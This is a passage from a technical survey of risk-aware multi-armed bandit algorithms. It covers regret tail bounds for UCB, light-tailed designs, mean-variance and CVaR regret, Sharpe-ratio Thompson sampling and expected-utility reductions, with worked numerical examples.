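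UCB1 already has such a margin when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Its bonus is the right size for normal rewards with variance 1, but rewards in that range have variance at most ¼, so the tail of its regret distribution falls at least as fast as about $1/x^4$. When rewards are normal with variance 1, UCB1 has the $1/x$ tail.

Even a margin of this size leaves a fairly high chance of exceeding a multiple of $\ln T$, because that chance falls only as a power of $\ln T$. Salomon and Audibert (2011), in *Robustness of anytime bandit policies*, report that the probability that UCB1's regret exceeds a fixed multiple of $\ln T/\Delta$ is at most of order $1/(\ln T)^3$. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million divides this bound by only 3.4. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2009), in *Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits*, found that the regret of UCB algorithms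 concentrates only at a polynomial rate, except in problems where the best arm always gives a reward above the second-best arm's mean, which makes an unlucky start impossible. They concluded that such algorithms might not suit a risk-averse decision-maker.

Salomon and Audibert showed that an algorithm can reduce the probability of regret exceeding order $\ln T$ to $1/T$ if it knows the horizon $T$ in advance. It does so by using $\ln T$ instead of $\ln t$ in its bonus from the start, which moves exploration to the early rounds. An algorithm that must work for every horizon cannot do this if it knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

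Their example has a safe arm that always pays ½ and a risky arm that is a coin with a success rate of either ¼ or ¾. The algorithm knows that these are the only possibilities. If the rate is ¼, a good algorithm tosses the coin only about $\ln N$ times in the first $N$ rounds. Suppose instead that the rate is ¾ and $N$ is a large multiple of $\ln T$. With a probability that is a power of $1/N$, and hence of $1/\ln T$, the coin's few tosses look like those of a coin with rate ¼. The algorithm then spends nearly all of the $N$ rounds on the safe arm, and its regret is already too high. This problem disappears if the algorithm knows the mean of the best arm, here ¾, because the safe arm's payoffs then show that it is not the best.

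### Light-tailed algorithms

Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, ask for a much stronger guarantee. They call an algorithm light-tailed if, for every $c>0$, the worst-case probability that regret exceeds $cT$ falls at least as fast as $\exp(-CT^\beta)$ for some positive $C$ and $\beta$, and heavy-tailed otherwise. A tail that decays as $1/x^4$ is therefore still heavy. They prove that no uniformly good algorithm is light-tailed, which follows from the link between the probability of very large regret and how often an algorithm pulls arms that look bad.

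A light tail is nevertheless compatible with a worst-case expected regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$. Simchi-Levi and colleagues obtain both by changing the bonus:

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\eta\ln T}{n}} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \frac{\sigma\sqrt{\eta\, T\ln T}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the arm's pull count, $\sigma$ measures the noise and $\eta$ is a tuning parameter. The new bonus is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{T/n}$. With 10,000 rounds, $\sigma = 1$ and $\eta = 2$, it is 4.3 instead of 0.43 after 100 pulls, and 0.086 instead of 0.061 after 5,000. The algorithm therefore explores heavily at first and then concentrates on the leader.

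With the old bonus and a gap of 0.5, one reward about 4.8 standard deviations below the mean could make UCB neglect the better arm for the whole run. With the new bonus, the arm's total reward has to fall about 430 below its expected value, plus an amount that grows with every pull. This shortfall is more than 25 standard deviations for any number of pulls. In general, the probability of such a failure falls like $\exp(-\Omega(\sqrt T))$, meaning that the exponent's magnitude grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt T$. Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that no algorithm with a worst-case regret close to $\sqrt T$ can improve on this rate.

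The new bonus increases regret on easy problems. In the same example, UCB pulls the worse arm about 62 times with the old bonus, for a regret of 31, and about 785 times with the new one, for a regret of about 390. For gaps from 0.1 to 1, regret with the new bonus is between about 270 and 410. Underestimating $\sigma$ does much less harm than with the old bonus, because it has the same effect as a smaller $\eta$, and the $\sqrt T$ in the exponent holds for any positive $\eta$.

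They also simulated two arms with means of 0.2 and 0.8 and a noise level of 1 for 500 rounds, with 5,000 runs per setting. Always pulling the better arm would earn 400 on average. With a small bonus parameter ($\sigma\sqrt\eta = 0.1$), ordinary UCB earned about 350 on average and the new version about 393. Ordinary UCB had a visible cluster of runs around 100, the average total from always pulling the worse arm. If such runs caused all of ordinary UCB's shortfall of 50, they would make up about one run in six. With a parameter of 0.8, ordinary UCB earned 390 on average, so it nearly matches the new version's average when well tuned.

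In *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023) cover the range between the two extremes. They study algorithms whose regret grows like $T^\beta$ on any fixed problem and like $T^\alpha$ in the worst case, where $\alpha \ge 1/2$ and $\beta \le \alpha$. The table combines their result with Fan and Glynn's for normal rewards. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, except in the regret for the first two rows.

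| Algorithm | Expected regret on a fixed problem | Chance of regret proportional to $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized | Lai–Robbins value, of order $\ln T$ | $T^{-1}$ |
| Optimized, with $1+b$ times the exploration | $1+b$ times as much | $T^{-(1+b)}$ |
| Regret of order $T^\beta$ allowed | $T^\beta$ | $\exp(-T^\beta)$ |

The $\sqrt T/n$ bonus corresponds to $\alpha=\beta=½$. Knowing the horizon $T$ does not change the best rate at which the probability of regret proportional to $T$ can fall. It does help with smaller regret on a fixed problem, where the probability of regret above $x$ can fall like $\exp(-T^\beta)$ if the algorithm knows $T$, but only like $\exp(-x^\beta)$ if it does not.

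### Heavy tails without a preference for safe arms

Making large regret unlikely is a different goal from preferring low-variance payoffs. Criteria such as mean-variance or CVaR, the average over the worst cases, change which arm counts as best. Simchi-Levi and colleagues keep the arm with the highest mean as the target and limit the risk that a run falls far short of it.

An algorithm can be neutral between safe and risky arms and still have a heavy regret tail. UCB1 gives tied arms equal shares of the pulls, whatever their variances, yet on normal rewards with a variance of 1 its regret has the $1/x$ tail. The tail comes from problems in which one arm is better, where neutrality between tied arms has no effect. Variance-aware UCB favours the noisier of two tied arms, and Audibert and colleagues found that its regret also concentrates only polynomially.

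The reverse combination is also possible. For example, one rule pulls each of two arms $T^{2/3}$ times and compares their average rewards. If the averages differ by less than $T^{-1/4}$, it commits to the arm with the less variable rewards. Otherwise, it commits to the arm with the higher average. With 10,000 rounds, it pulls each arm 464 times before committing, and the threshold is 0.1. On levers A and B, it commits to A in about 98% of runs, and this share approaches 100% as the horizon grows. If B instead pays +1 with probability 0.75 and −1 otherwise, its mean is 0.5, and the chance that the rule commits to A is below $10^{-18}$.

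This rule is light-tailed, because a regret proportional to $T$ requires an average of $T^{2/3}$ rewards to be wrong by a fixed amount. It is also no-regret, since its regret grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$. But its regret is high. When B's mean is 0.5, the test pulls of A alone add 232 to the regret, and a safe arm that is worse by slightly less than 0.1 can add nearly 1,000 over the run.

ε-Greedy with $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$ combines a preference for safe arms with frequent large losses, since most runs can stay on A for a very long time even when B pays +1 with probability 0.55. If A is the better lever, this cannot happen, because A's average never falls below its mean. Bad luck can then only push the algorithm away from B, and the preference for the safe arm reduces regret.

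## Regret measured by mean and variance

All the guarantees described so far, including those that limit how often a run falls far short, compare an algorithm with the arm that has the highest mean. Someone who would accept a lower mean for steadier payoffs needs a different benchmark. Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on choosing investments offers one, a score that combines the mean and the variance of a return.

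Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013), in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, apply this idea to bandits. They give each arm the score

$$\mathrm{MV}_a = \sigma_a^2 - \rho\,\mu_a ,$$

where $\rho \ge 0$ is the risk tolerance and a lower score is better. With $\rho = 0$ only the variance counts, and as $\rho$ grows the ranking approaches the ordinary one by means.

Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 0, and lever B gives +1 with probability 0.75 and −1 otherwise. B has a mean reward of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75.

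| Risk tolerance | Score of A | Score of B | Better lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho = 1$ | 0 | 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 | A |
| $\rho = 2$ | 0 | 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 | B |

A chooser with tolerance $\rho$ accepts an extra variance of $\sigma^2$ only if the mean rises by at least $\sigma^2/\rho$. For B, the required increase is 0.75 at the lower tolerance and 0.375 at the higher one. Unlike ε-Greedy's choices, this chooser's choices also depend on the size of the payoffs. If every payoff were 100 times as large, B would have a mean of 50 and a variance of 7,500, and a chooser with $\rho = 2$ would switch to A.

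### Variance from switching between arms

Sani and colleagues apply the same score to the algorithm's own rewards. They compute it from the mean and variance of the rewards in one run, then subtract the score of the rewards that the best-scoring arm would have produced. This regret is per round, so multiplying it by $T$ gives a total comparable with ordinary regret.

Under this definition, but not under ordinary regret, switching between equally good arms can add regret. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0, another always gives 1, and $\rho = 0$. Both arms have zero variance, so always pulling either one gives zero regret. An algorithm that alternates between them receives 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, a sequence with a variance of ¼, so its total regret over 10,000 rounds is 2,500. Sani and colleagues call this extra regret exploration risk.

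For two arms, let $\Delta$ be the difference between their means and $D$ the difference between their mean-variance scores. If the algorithm pulls the arm with the worse score $N$ times in $T$ rounds, its total regret is approximately

$$N D + \frac{N(T-N)}{T}\,\Delta^2 .$$

The term $ND$ is the usual regret from pulling the worse arm. The other term is the variance from mixing rewards with different means, and it is largest when each arm gets half the pulls. When $N$ is small compared with $T$, each pull of the worse arm adds about $D + \Delta^2$ to the regret. If the arms have equal means, only $ND$ remains, and $D$ is the difference between their variances.

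Judging the whole sequence also complicates the benchmark, because even a player who knows every distribution may do better by switching arms. *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure* (Vakili and Zhao, 2016) gives an example with two rounds, $\rho = 1$, and two normal arms. Arm 1 has mean 0 and variance 1, and arm 2 has mean 1 and variance 2.1, so arm 1 has the slightly better score. Always pulling arm 1 gives an expected total score of 1. Pulling arm 1 once and then switching to arm 2 if the first reward was at least 0.5 lowers this to about 0.66. After a high first reward, arm 2 is more likely to produce a second reward close to it, so the sequence varies less. The paper proves that such switching can improve on the best single arm by at most a constant if one arm has a strictly better score, and by at most an amount of order $\ln T$ otherwise. The best single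 arm is therefore a good benchmark over many rounds.

### Two algorithms and their bounds

Sani and colleagues adapt UCB1 to the new score. Their algorithm, MV-LCB, estimates each arm's mean-variance and subtracts a bonus, because low scores are good. It then pulls the arm with the lowest value of

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MV}}_a - (5+\rho)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N_a}} ,$$

where $\delta$ sets the confidence level. For a known horizon they use $\delta = 1/T^2$. The bonus is large because the algorithm has to estimate a variance as well as a mean. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\rho = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, it is still about 0.26 after 5,000 pulls. If the arms' scores differ by 0.1, the worse arm gets about 32% of the pulls.

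They prove that on a fixed problem with one best arm, a simplified version of the regret grows at most like $(\ln T)^2$. The simplified version can differ from the true regret by an amount of order $\sqrt T$, so this did not establish a logarithmic rate. Vakili and Zhao show that MV-LCB's expected regret is of order $\ln T$ on any fixed problem with one best arm, and that no uniformly good algorithm can achieve a lower order for reward families with one unknown parameter. In the lower bound, as in the Lai–Robbins bound, the algorithm has to pull an inferior arm about $(\ln T)/d$ times, where $d$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each of these pulls adds $D + \Delta^2$ to the regret.

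MV-LCB fails when two arms have the same mean-variance score but means that differ by $\Delta$. It keeps pulling both, as UCB1 does with tied arms. Mixing arms with different means adds as much as $\Delta^2/4$ per round to the regret, so the total regret grows in proportion to $T$.

Sani and colleagues' other algorithm, ExpExp, avoids this by committing to one arm. It pulls every arm equally often for $K(T/14)^{2/3}$ rounds and then plays the arm with the best estimated score until the end. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, it explores for about 160 rounds. Their bound on its total regret is $2KT^{2/3}$ whatever the arms' distributions are, or about 1,860 in this example.

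### Why the worst case is harder

Sani and colleagues left open whether $T^{2/3}$ is the best possible worst-case rate, and Vakili and Zhao prove that it is. In the ordinary bandit problem, $\sqrt T$ is achievable. The rates differ because exploration adds a different amount of regret under each objective. In the table, $g$ is the gap between two arms' scores under each objective, and the arms' means are far apart in the mean-variance case. Constants and logarithms are omitted.

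| | Ordinary regret | Mean-variance regret |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one exploratory pull | $g$ | 1 |
| Pulls needed to tell the arms apart | $1/g^2$ | $1/g^2$ |
| Total cost of exploring | $1/g$ | $1/g^2$ |
| Cost of staying on the worse arm | $gT$ | $gT$ |
| Gap at which the two costs are equal | $T^{-1/2}$ | $T^{-1/3}$ |
| Worst-case regret | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |

When regret is measured by mean-variance, exploring an arm can add substantial regret even if its mean-variance is close to the best arm's. Each exploratory pull still adds about $\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two arms' mean rewards. Over $T$ rounds, worst-case regret grows as $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for regret measured by expected reward. For a million rounds, these rates give 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

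Vakili and Zhao's proof uses a normal arm with mean ¾ and a coin that pays 0 or 1, with $\rho = 0$. The coin pays 1 with probability either $¼ + 2D$ or $¼ - 2D$, and the normal arm's variance lies halfway between the coin's two possible variances. With $D = 0.02$, these probabilities are 0.29 and 0.21. If the probability is 0.29, the normal arm is better because its variance is 0.02 lower, but each toss of the coin also adds about $0.46^2 = 0.21$ to the regret because the two arms' means differ by 0.46. Frequent tosses therefore add a lot of regret, but an algorithm that rarely tosses the coin cannot determine which probability it has.

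The best algorithms for the two settings need different amounts of exploration. A schedule with about $T^{2/3}$ exploratory rounds attains the worst-case rate, while slightly more than $\ln T$ such rounds are enough on a fixed problem. Vakili and Zhao leave open whether a single algorithm can achieve the best rate in both settings without retuning.

### Rewards set by an adversary

The switching cost becomes an impossibility result when an adversary chooses the rewards. Even-Dar, Kearns and Wortman, in *Risk-Sensitive Online Learning*, consider a player who divides a unit of money among several experts, for example stocks, and sees what all of them earned after each round. With returns alone, algorithms exist whose average return approaches that of the best expert. Even-Dar and colleagues ask whether the same is possible for two measures that include risk:

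- The Sharpe ratio is the mean return divided by its standard deviation.
- Their "mean-variance" is the mean minus the *standard deviation*, a different formula from that of Sani and colleagues.

They prove for both measures that no algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best expert's score at all sufficiently late times. The proof for the Sharpe ratio uses two experts and three time periods of equal length.

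| | Stretch 1 | Stretch 2 | Stretch 3 | Ratio after stretch 2 | Ratio after stretch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.94 |
| Expert 2 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 10 | 1.24 |

After stretch 2, the best expert is the steady one, with a ratio of 10. If the player's average return is at least 0.012 by then, the standard deviation must be at least 0.002, because no expert paid more than 0.01 in stretch 2. The player's ratio is then at most 6. If the average is below 0.012, the best possible record is 0.012 throughout the first two stretches and 0.05 in the last, which gives a final ratio of 1.38, well below 1.94. So no player can match the best expert at both times, even knowing all the returns in advance.

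The proof for the mean minus the standard deviation needs uncertainty. Expert 1 returns 0 or 2 with equal probability for $n$ rounds and then always returns 1, while expert 2 always returns ¼. After $n$ rounds, expert 2 has the better score, ¼ against about 0. After $2n$ rounds, expert 1 has the better score, about 0.29, because its mean is about 1 and its standard deviation is about 0.71.

A player who starts with expert 2 and then moves to expert 1 cannot catch up, because the jump from ¼ to 1 raises the standard deviation by as much as the mean, so the score stays at ¼. Putting some money on expert 1 from the start improves the final score but lowers the score after $n$ rounds. For long sequences, Even-Dar and colleagues' inequalities together imply that the player's score must be at least about 0.01 below the best expert's at one of the two times. The player cannot avoid this by backing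 expert 1 only in its winning rounds, because those rounds are unpredictable.

In the ordinary problem, a player who finds a better expert can switch and earn the same as that expert from then on, whatever the earlier rewards were. With a variance term, earlier rewards still hurt the player's performance after the switch, because every new reward that differs from them adds to the variance.

Even-Dar and colleagues obtain positive results by weakening the goal in two ways. One uses an existing algorithm called Prod, which multiplies each expert's weight by one plus a multiple of its latest return. For returns between −0.1 and 0.1 and a suitable setting, they show that for every expert

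$$1.11\,\bar R_{\text{Prod}} - 0.47\,V_{\text{Prod}} \;\ge\; 0.91\,\bar R_{\text{expert}} - 0.53\,V_{\text{expert}} - \text{(a term that vanishes over time)},$$

where $\bar R$ is the average return and $V$ its variance. The coefficients differ on the two sides, so the shortfall need not vanish. If both had zero variance, for example, Prod could earn 18% less than the expert. The other approach measures risk only locally, as the squared difference between each return and the average over a recent window. Old returns then stop counting, and a standard algorithm achieves vanishing regret if its gains include this penalty and the window is much shorter than $\sqrt T$.

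In their experiment on 469 stocks over 1,632 trading days, Prod, the version with a local risk penalty and two standard algorithms all ended, at every positive learning rate they tried, with less wealth than an equal split among the stocks.

### Variance in the algorithm's decisions

Another way to put variance into regret is to score each round separately. Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao (2019), in *Decision Variance in Risk-Averse Online Learning*, calculate the mean-variance of the reward in round $t$ across all possible runs, and add up these scores. For two arms, the regret is

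$$D\,\mathbb{E}[N] + \Delta^2 \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(1-p_t),$$

where $N$ is the number of pulls of the worse arm and $p_t$ is the probability of pulling it in round $t$. The term with $\Delta^2$ is the variance caused by the algorithm's own decisions. It is zero if every run makes the same choice in round $t$, and largest if the choice is a coin toss.

This criterion can rank two algorithms in the opposite order from the previous one. The arms that always pay 0 and 1 again provide an example, with $\rho = 0$ and 10,000 rounds. One algorithm alternates between the arms, and another tosses a coin once to choose an arm and pulls it in every round.

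| What the variance measures | Alternating | One coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between rounds of one run | ¼ | 0 |
| Differences between runs in each round | 0 | ¼ |
| Differences between runs in the total | 0 | 5,000² |

Sani and colleagues use this pair to show that low variance within a run can occur alongside high variance between runs. The appropriate measure depends on who bears the risk. An investor worried about volatility cares about fluctuations over time, someone saving for retirement cares about the final total, and in a clinical trial each round is a different patient.

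Vakili and colleagues state that every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least $T/(4e)$, about 9% of $T$, under the per-round measure, even if it sees the rewards of all arms. The proof has a gap because it compares two problems using a lemma that requires the same algorithm in both, but it reverses the algorithm's choices in certain rounds, and these rounds differ between the problems. In both problems the arms' scores differ by only about $0.23/\sqrt T$, so an algorithm that always pulls arm 1 has a regret of at most about 23 over 10,000 rounds, while the stated minimum is 920.

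That algorithm does badly on other problems, but a better rule avoids linear regret. Suppose the algorithm sees both arms' rewards in every round and pulls arm 1 in round $t$ unless arm 2's estimated score is better by more than $t^{-1/4}$. If arm 2 is better by a fixed amount, different runs choose different arms only around the time the threshold falls to that amount. This period lasts at most about $T^{3/4}$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Before then, the algorithm pulls the worse arm, and its total loss from doing so is also at most of order $T^{3/4}$. The same idea works with bandit feedback if the algorithm fixes its exploratory rounds in advance.

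Some standard algorithms do have linear regret. In Vakili and colleagues' simulations, MV-LCB's regret approaches linear growth as the arms' mean-variance scores get closer but their means stay different. An algorithm that pulls all remaining arms in blocks and eliminates the clearly worse ones has much lower regret when the scores are equal, because its order of pulls hardly varies between runs.

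### Thompson sampling for the Sharpe ratio

When the rewards come from fixed distributions, the adversarial impossibility result does not apply, and logarithmic regret is possible for a ratio too. Shah, Khurshid and Ghatak (2025), in *Order Optimal Regret Bounds for Sharpe Ratio Optimization under Thompson Sampling*, use a modified ratio,

$$\xi_a = \frac{\mu_a}{L_0 + \rho\,\sigma_a^2},$$

where the small constant $L_0$ keeps the denominator away from zero. Here a larger $\rho$ means *more* aversion to risk, the opposite of its meaning in the mean-variance score. For normal rewards with unknown means and variances, each round of their algorithm has three steps:

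1. For every arm, draw a plausible variance from the posterior distribution.
2. Draw a plausible mean from a normal distribution centred on the arm's average, with variance $1/N_a$.
3. Pull the arm whose drawn mean and variance give the highest ratio.

Regret again depends on the ratio of the whole reward sequence, so it includes the loss from switching between arms. Shah and colleagues give upper and lower bounds of order $\ln T$. As printed, the upper bound also includes a term for every pull of the best arm, which would make it linear, but expanding the ratio directly leaves terms only for pulls of inferior arms. More importantly, the proof requires the arm with the best ratio to have a strictly higher mean than the others. This excludes tied arms and cases where a safe arm has the best ratio despite a lower mean.

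The ratio also ranks arms with equal means inconsistently. Suppose two arms have variances of 1 and 4, with $L_0 = 0.5$ and $\rho = 1$. If both means are 1, the ratios are 0.67 and 0.22, so the safer arm ranks higher. If both means are 0, the ratios are equal. If both means are −1, the ratios are −0.67 and −0.22, so the riskier arm ranks higher. The original Sharpe ratio subtracts the return of a risk-free investment from the mean, so the ranking reverses at that return instead. Adding a constant to every payoff changes all mean-variance scores equally, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

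### How ε-Greedy does under mean-variance regret

With tied arms, mean-variance regret does what ordinary regret cannot, and distinguishes between ways of dividing the pulls. Suppose lever A always pays ½ and lever B is a fair coin that pays 0 or 1. Each pull of B costs its variance of ¼, whatever the value of $\rho$. Over 10,000 rounds, the regret under the criterion of Sani and colleagues is about:

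- 545 for ε-Greedy with a constant $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, which pulls B about 2,180 times
- 1,250 for UCB1, which splits its pulls about evenly
- 2,300 for variance-aware UCB, which pulls B about 92% of the time

If $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks as Haupt and Narayanan's theorem requires, ε-Greedy's share of pulls of B goes to zero, so its regret per round on these levers does too, but it is still far from optimal. B wins its first pull half of the time, and it then stays ahead for $T$ rounds with probability about $0.8/\sqrt T$. In these runs ε-Greedy pulls B almost every time, so its expected regret grows at least like $\sqrt T$, compared with $\ln T$ for MV-LCB.

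The good result also depends on one arm being constant. When both arms are noisy and have equal means, Haupt and Narayanan's simulations suggest that ε-Greedy keeps giving the riskier arm a positive share of the pulls. If that share persists, mean-variance regret grows linearly.

When the means differ, ε-Greedy can favor either lever when the other is better, because it has no parameter for risk tolerance. For the levers in the first table, A has the better mean-variance score at $\rho = 1$, but a no-regret schedule eventually moves ε-Greedy to B, where it loses 0.25 per round by that criterion. At $\rho = 2$, B is better, but early bad luck can keep ε-Greedy on A.

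With the same levers and $\rho = 1$, an algorithm must pull A almost always to keep mean-variance regret low. This loses 0.5 of mean reward per round, which gives an ordinary regret of about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. Whenever the arm with the best mean-variance score is not an arm with the highest mean, no algorithm can make both ordinary and mean-variance regret per round vanish. A user who chooses mean-variance regret must therefore decide how much mean reward to give up, by setting $\rho$.

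The criterion can also favor a lever that nobody should choose. Lever A pays 0, and another lever pays 0 or 10 with equal chance. The second lever never pays less than A, but its mean is 5 and its variance is 25, so at $\rho = 1$ it scores 20 and A scores 0. Lower scores are better, so the criterion prefers A. Sani and colleagues acknowledge this defect and note that mean-variance agrees with expected utility theory only when rewards are normally distributed.

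Variance also counts gains and losses alike. Lever C, which has frequent small gains and rare large losses, has the same mean and variance as its mirror image. The mean-variance criterion therefore ranks them equally at every risk tolerance, although someone who fears large losses would prefer the mirror image.

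## Tail risk, utility and survival as objectives

*A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan, 2022) reviews alternatives to mean-variance for uses such as drug trials and investment, where the average reward does not settle which option is better. Some of these objectives score the reward distribution of a single arm. Others score the learner's whole sequence of rewards, its uncertainty about the arms, or the chance that losses force it to stop.

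### The average of the worst outcomes

The conditional value at risk of an arm at level $\alpha$, or CVaR, is its average reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. At $\alpha = 1$ it equals the mean, and as $\alpha$ falls to 0 it approaches the worst possible reward. The general formula, which Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2020) use in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, is

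$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \sup_{x} \left\{ x - \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(x - X)^+\big] \right\},$$

where $X$ is the reward and $(x-X)^+$ is the amount by which it falls short of the threshold $x$, or zero if it does not. Take lever B, which pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, at $\alpha = 0.9$. The best threshold is $x = 1$. B falls short of it by 2 half of the time, so the average shortfall is 1 and the CVaR is $1 - 1/0.9 = -0.11$.

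All four levers in the next table have a mean reward of 0. Lever C gives −2 with probability 0.1 and +2/9 otherwise, and its mirror image gives +2 with probability 0.1 and −2/9 otherwise.

| Lever | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.9$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −0.11 | 0 |
| C | −2 | −0.22 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Mirror image of C | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0 |

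Lever A has the highest CVaR at every level below 1. This follows from the formula, which uses the same average shortfall below a threshold as the test for second-order stochastic dominance. If one arm dominates another, its average shortfall is no larger at any threshold, so its CVaR is at least as high at every level.

Among the other three levers, the ranking at $\alpha = 0.9$ is the reverse of the ranking at $\alpha = 0.1$. Changing $\alpha$ therefore does more than adjust the degree of caution. Someone who fears C's rare large loss has to choose a low $\alpha$, because at high $\alpha$ the many small losses of C's mirror image count for more.

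CVaR also avoids the worst defect of mean-variance, which can rank a lever that always pays 0 above one that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. At $\alpha = 0.75$ the second lever has a CVaR of 3.3. But at $\alpha = 0.5$ or below, both levers have a CVaR of 0, because the 10s lie outside the worst half of outcomes.

### Learning which arm has the best tail

Baudry and colleagues define CVaR regret as ordinary regret with each arm's mean replaced by its CVaR:

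$$\sum_a \Delta_a^{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}[N_a(T)], \qquad \Delta_a^{\alpha} = \max_{a'} \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(F_{a'}) - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(F_a).$$

Suppose the safe arm always gives a reward of ½, and the risky arm gives 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the risky arm's CVaR is 0.4, so the safe arm is better by 0.1 on CVaR, although its mean is lower by 0.2. A learner with low CVaR regret therefore has an ordinary regret of about 2,000 over 10,000 rounds. The risky arm would need a success rate of 0.75 to match the safe arm's CVaR, so a learner with $\alpha = 0.5$ will give up as much as 0.25 in mean reward per round for certainty.

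The Lai–Robbins argument carries over to CVaR regret. Baudry and colleagues prove that a uniformly good algorithm under this measure must pull an inferior arm at least about $\ln T/\mathcal{K}_a$ times, where $\mathcal{K}_a$ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between that arm's distribution and one whose CVaR is at least as high as the best arm's. If the learner knows that the risky arm is a coin, the closest such distribution is a coin with a success rate of 0.75. The divergence is 0.0064, so the bound is about 1,440 tosses in 10,000 rounds.

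Tamkin, Keramati and colleagues proposed an optimistic algorithm, CVaR-UCB, in 2019. Liang (2021), in *Distributionally-Aware Exploration for CVaR Bandits*, sets it out together with its proof. With rewards between 0 and $U$ and $n$ rounds, it scores each arm as follows:

1. List the arm's past rewards in order.
2. Take the lowest share $\sqrt{\ln(2n^2)/(2N_a)}$ of them and replace each with $U$.
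3. Compute the CVaR of the altered list, and pull the arm with the highest result.

The share in step 2 is the largest likely difference, at any point, between the observed distribution and the true one. Suppose the coin has paid 0 in 300 of 1,000 tosses, with $n = 10{,}000$. The algorithm treats 98 of the 300 zeros as ones, which raises the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ from 0.40 to 0.60, so it tosses the coin again. It stops favouring the coin after about 3,800 tosses.

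Once the algorithm has pulled the safe arm about 40 times, the arm gets no bonus, because the algorithm then replaces fewer than half of the arm's rewards and the worst half stays at exactly ½. Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi (2018) propose U-UCB in *A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria*. It instead adds a bonus that depends only on the pull count, which amounts to shifting every past reward upwards.

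Liang's slides give two bounds on the CVaR regret of CVaR-UCB with $K$ arms:

$$\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a^\alpha>0} \frac{4U^2 \ln(\sqrt2\, n)}{\alpha^2 \Delta_a^\alpha} + 3\sum_a \Delta_a^\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4U}{\alpha}\sqrt{nK\ln(\sqrt2\, n)} + 3KU .$$

The factor $1/\alpha^2$ appears because an error of $\eta$ in the distribution can change the CVaR by up to $U\eta/\alpha$. The learner must therefore estimate the distribution to within about $\alpha\Delta^\alpha/U$, and the number of pulls needed grows with the inverse square of that precision. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the first bound is 400 times its value for the mean.

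Baudry and colleagues match the lower bound with two versions of Thompson sampling. One, M-CVTS, handles rewards that take a known, finite set of values. It draws probabilities for these values from the posterior and computes the CVaR they imply. For the coin, it draws a success rate from a Beta distribution and pulls the coin if the rate exceeds 0.75. After 70 wins in 100 tosses, this happens about 12% of the time. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which needs only a draw above ½, would choose the coin almost every time.

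B-CVTS handles continuous rewards with a known upper limit and has no explicit prior. It adds the upper limit to the list of an arm's past rewards, gives every entry a random weight, and computes the CVaR of the weighted list. The added entry occasionally makes an arm with a poor record look good, so the algorithm keeps testing it. Both algorithms attain the lower bound, including its constant. The main experiment used a crop simulator to recommend planting dates for maize, where yields have a natural maximum but no standard distribution. CVaR-UCB generally did better than U-UCB there, and both Thompson algorithms did better than either.

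*Beyond Expected Values* (2026) uses the same idea in Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates possible futures and treats each choice among branches as a bandit problem. A branch's returns change as the search below it improves, so the paper adds a bonus proportional to $t^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ to the sampled CVaR, where $n$ is the branch's pull count. This bonus grows much faster over time than a logarithmic one.

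Low CVaR regret, like low ordinary regret, leaves some choices open. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a lever that always pays 0 has the same CVaR as one that pays 0 or 10, so a learner who always picks the first has zero CVaR regret but earns 5 less per round on average than they could. CVaR-UCB happens to choose well here. It scores the second lever as if some of its zeros were 10s, which lifts the score above 0. The same change does nothing for the first lever, so the algorithm pulls the second almost every time.

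### Expected utility as an ordinary bandit

Existing regret theory covers expected utility. If a chooser values a reward $r$ at $u(r)$, the learner can replace each reward by its utility as it arrives and run any standard algorithm on the result. Every regret bound then applies, with the gaps between arms measured in mean utility instead of mean reward. Cassel and colleagues note that any score that is linear in the reward distribution reduces to the ordinary problem in the same way. The average squared shortfall below a fixed target is another such score.

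For the person with $u(x) = 1 - e^{-x}$, lever A has an expected utility of 0, B −0.54, C −0.46 and the mirror image of C −0.14. When UCB1 runs on the raw payoffs, it pulls A and B about equally often. When it runs on utilities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, it pulls B only about 240 times in 10,000 rounds. Entropic risk, $-\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{-X}]$, gives the same ranking because it is this person's certainty equivalent. Only the units of regret change, from utility to payoff, so each pull of B adds 0.43 instead of 0.54.

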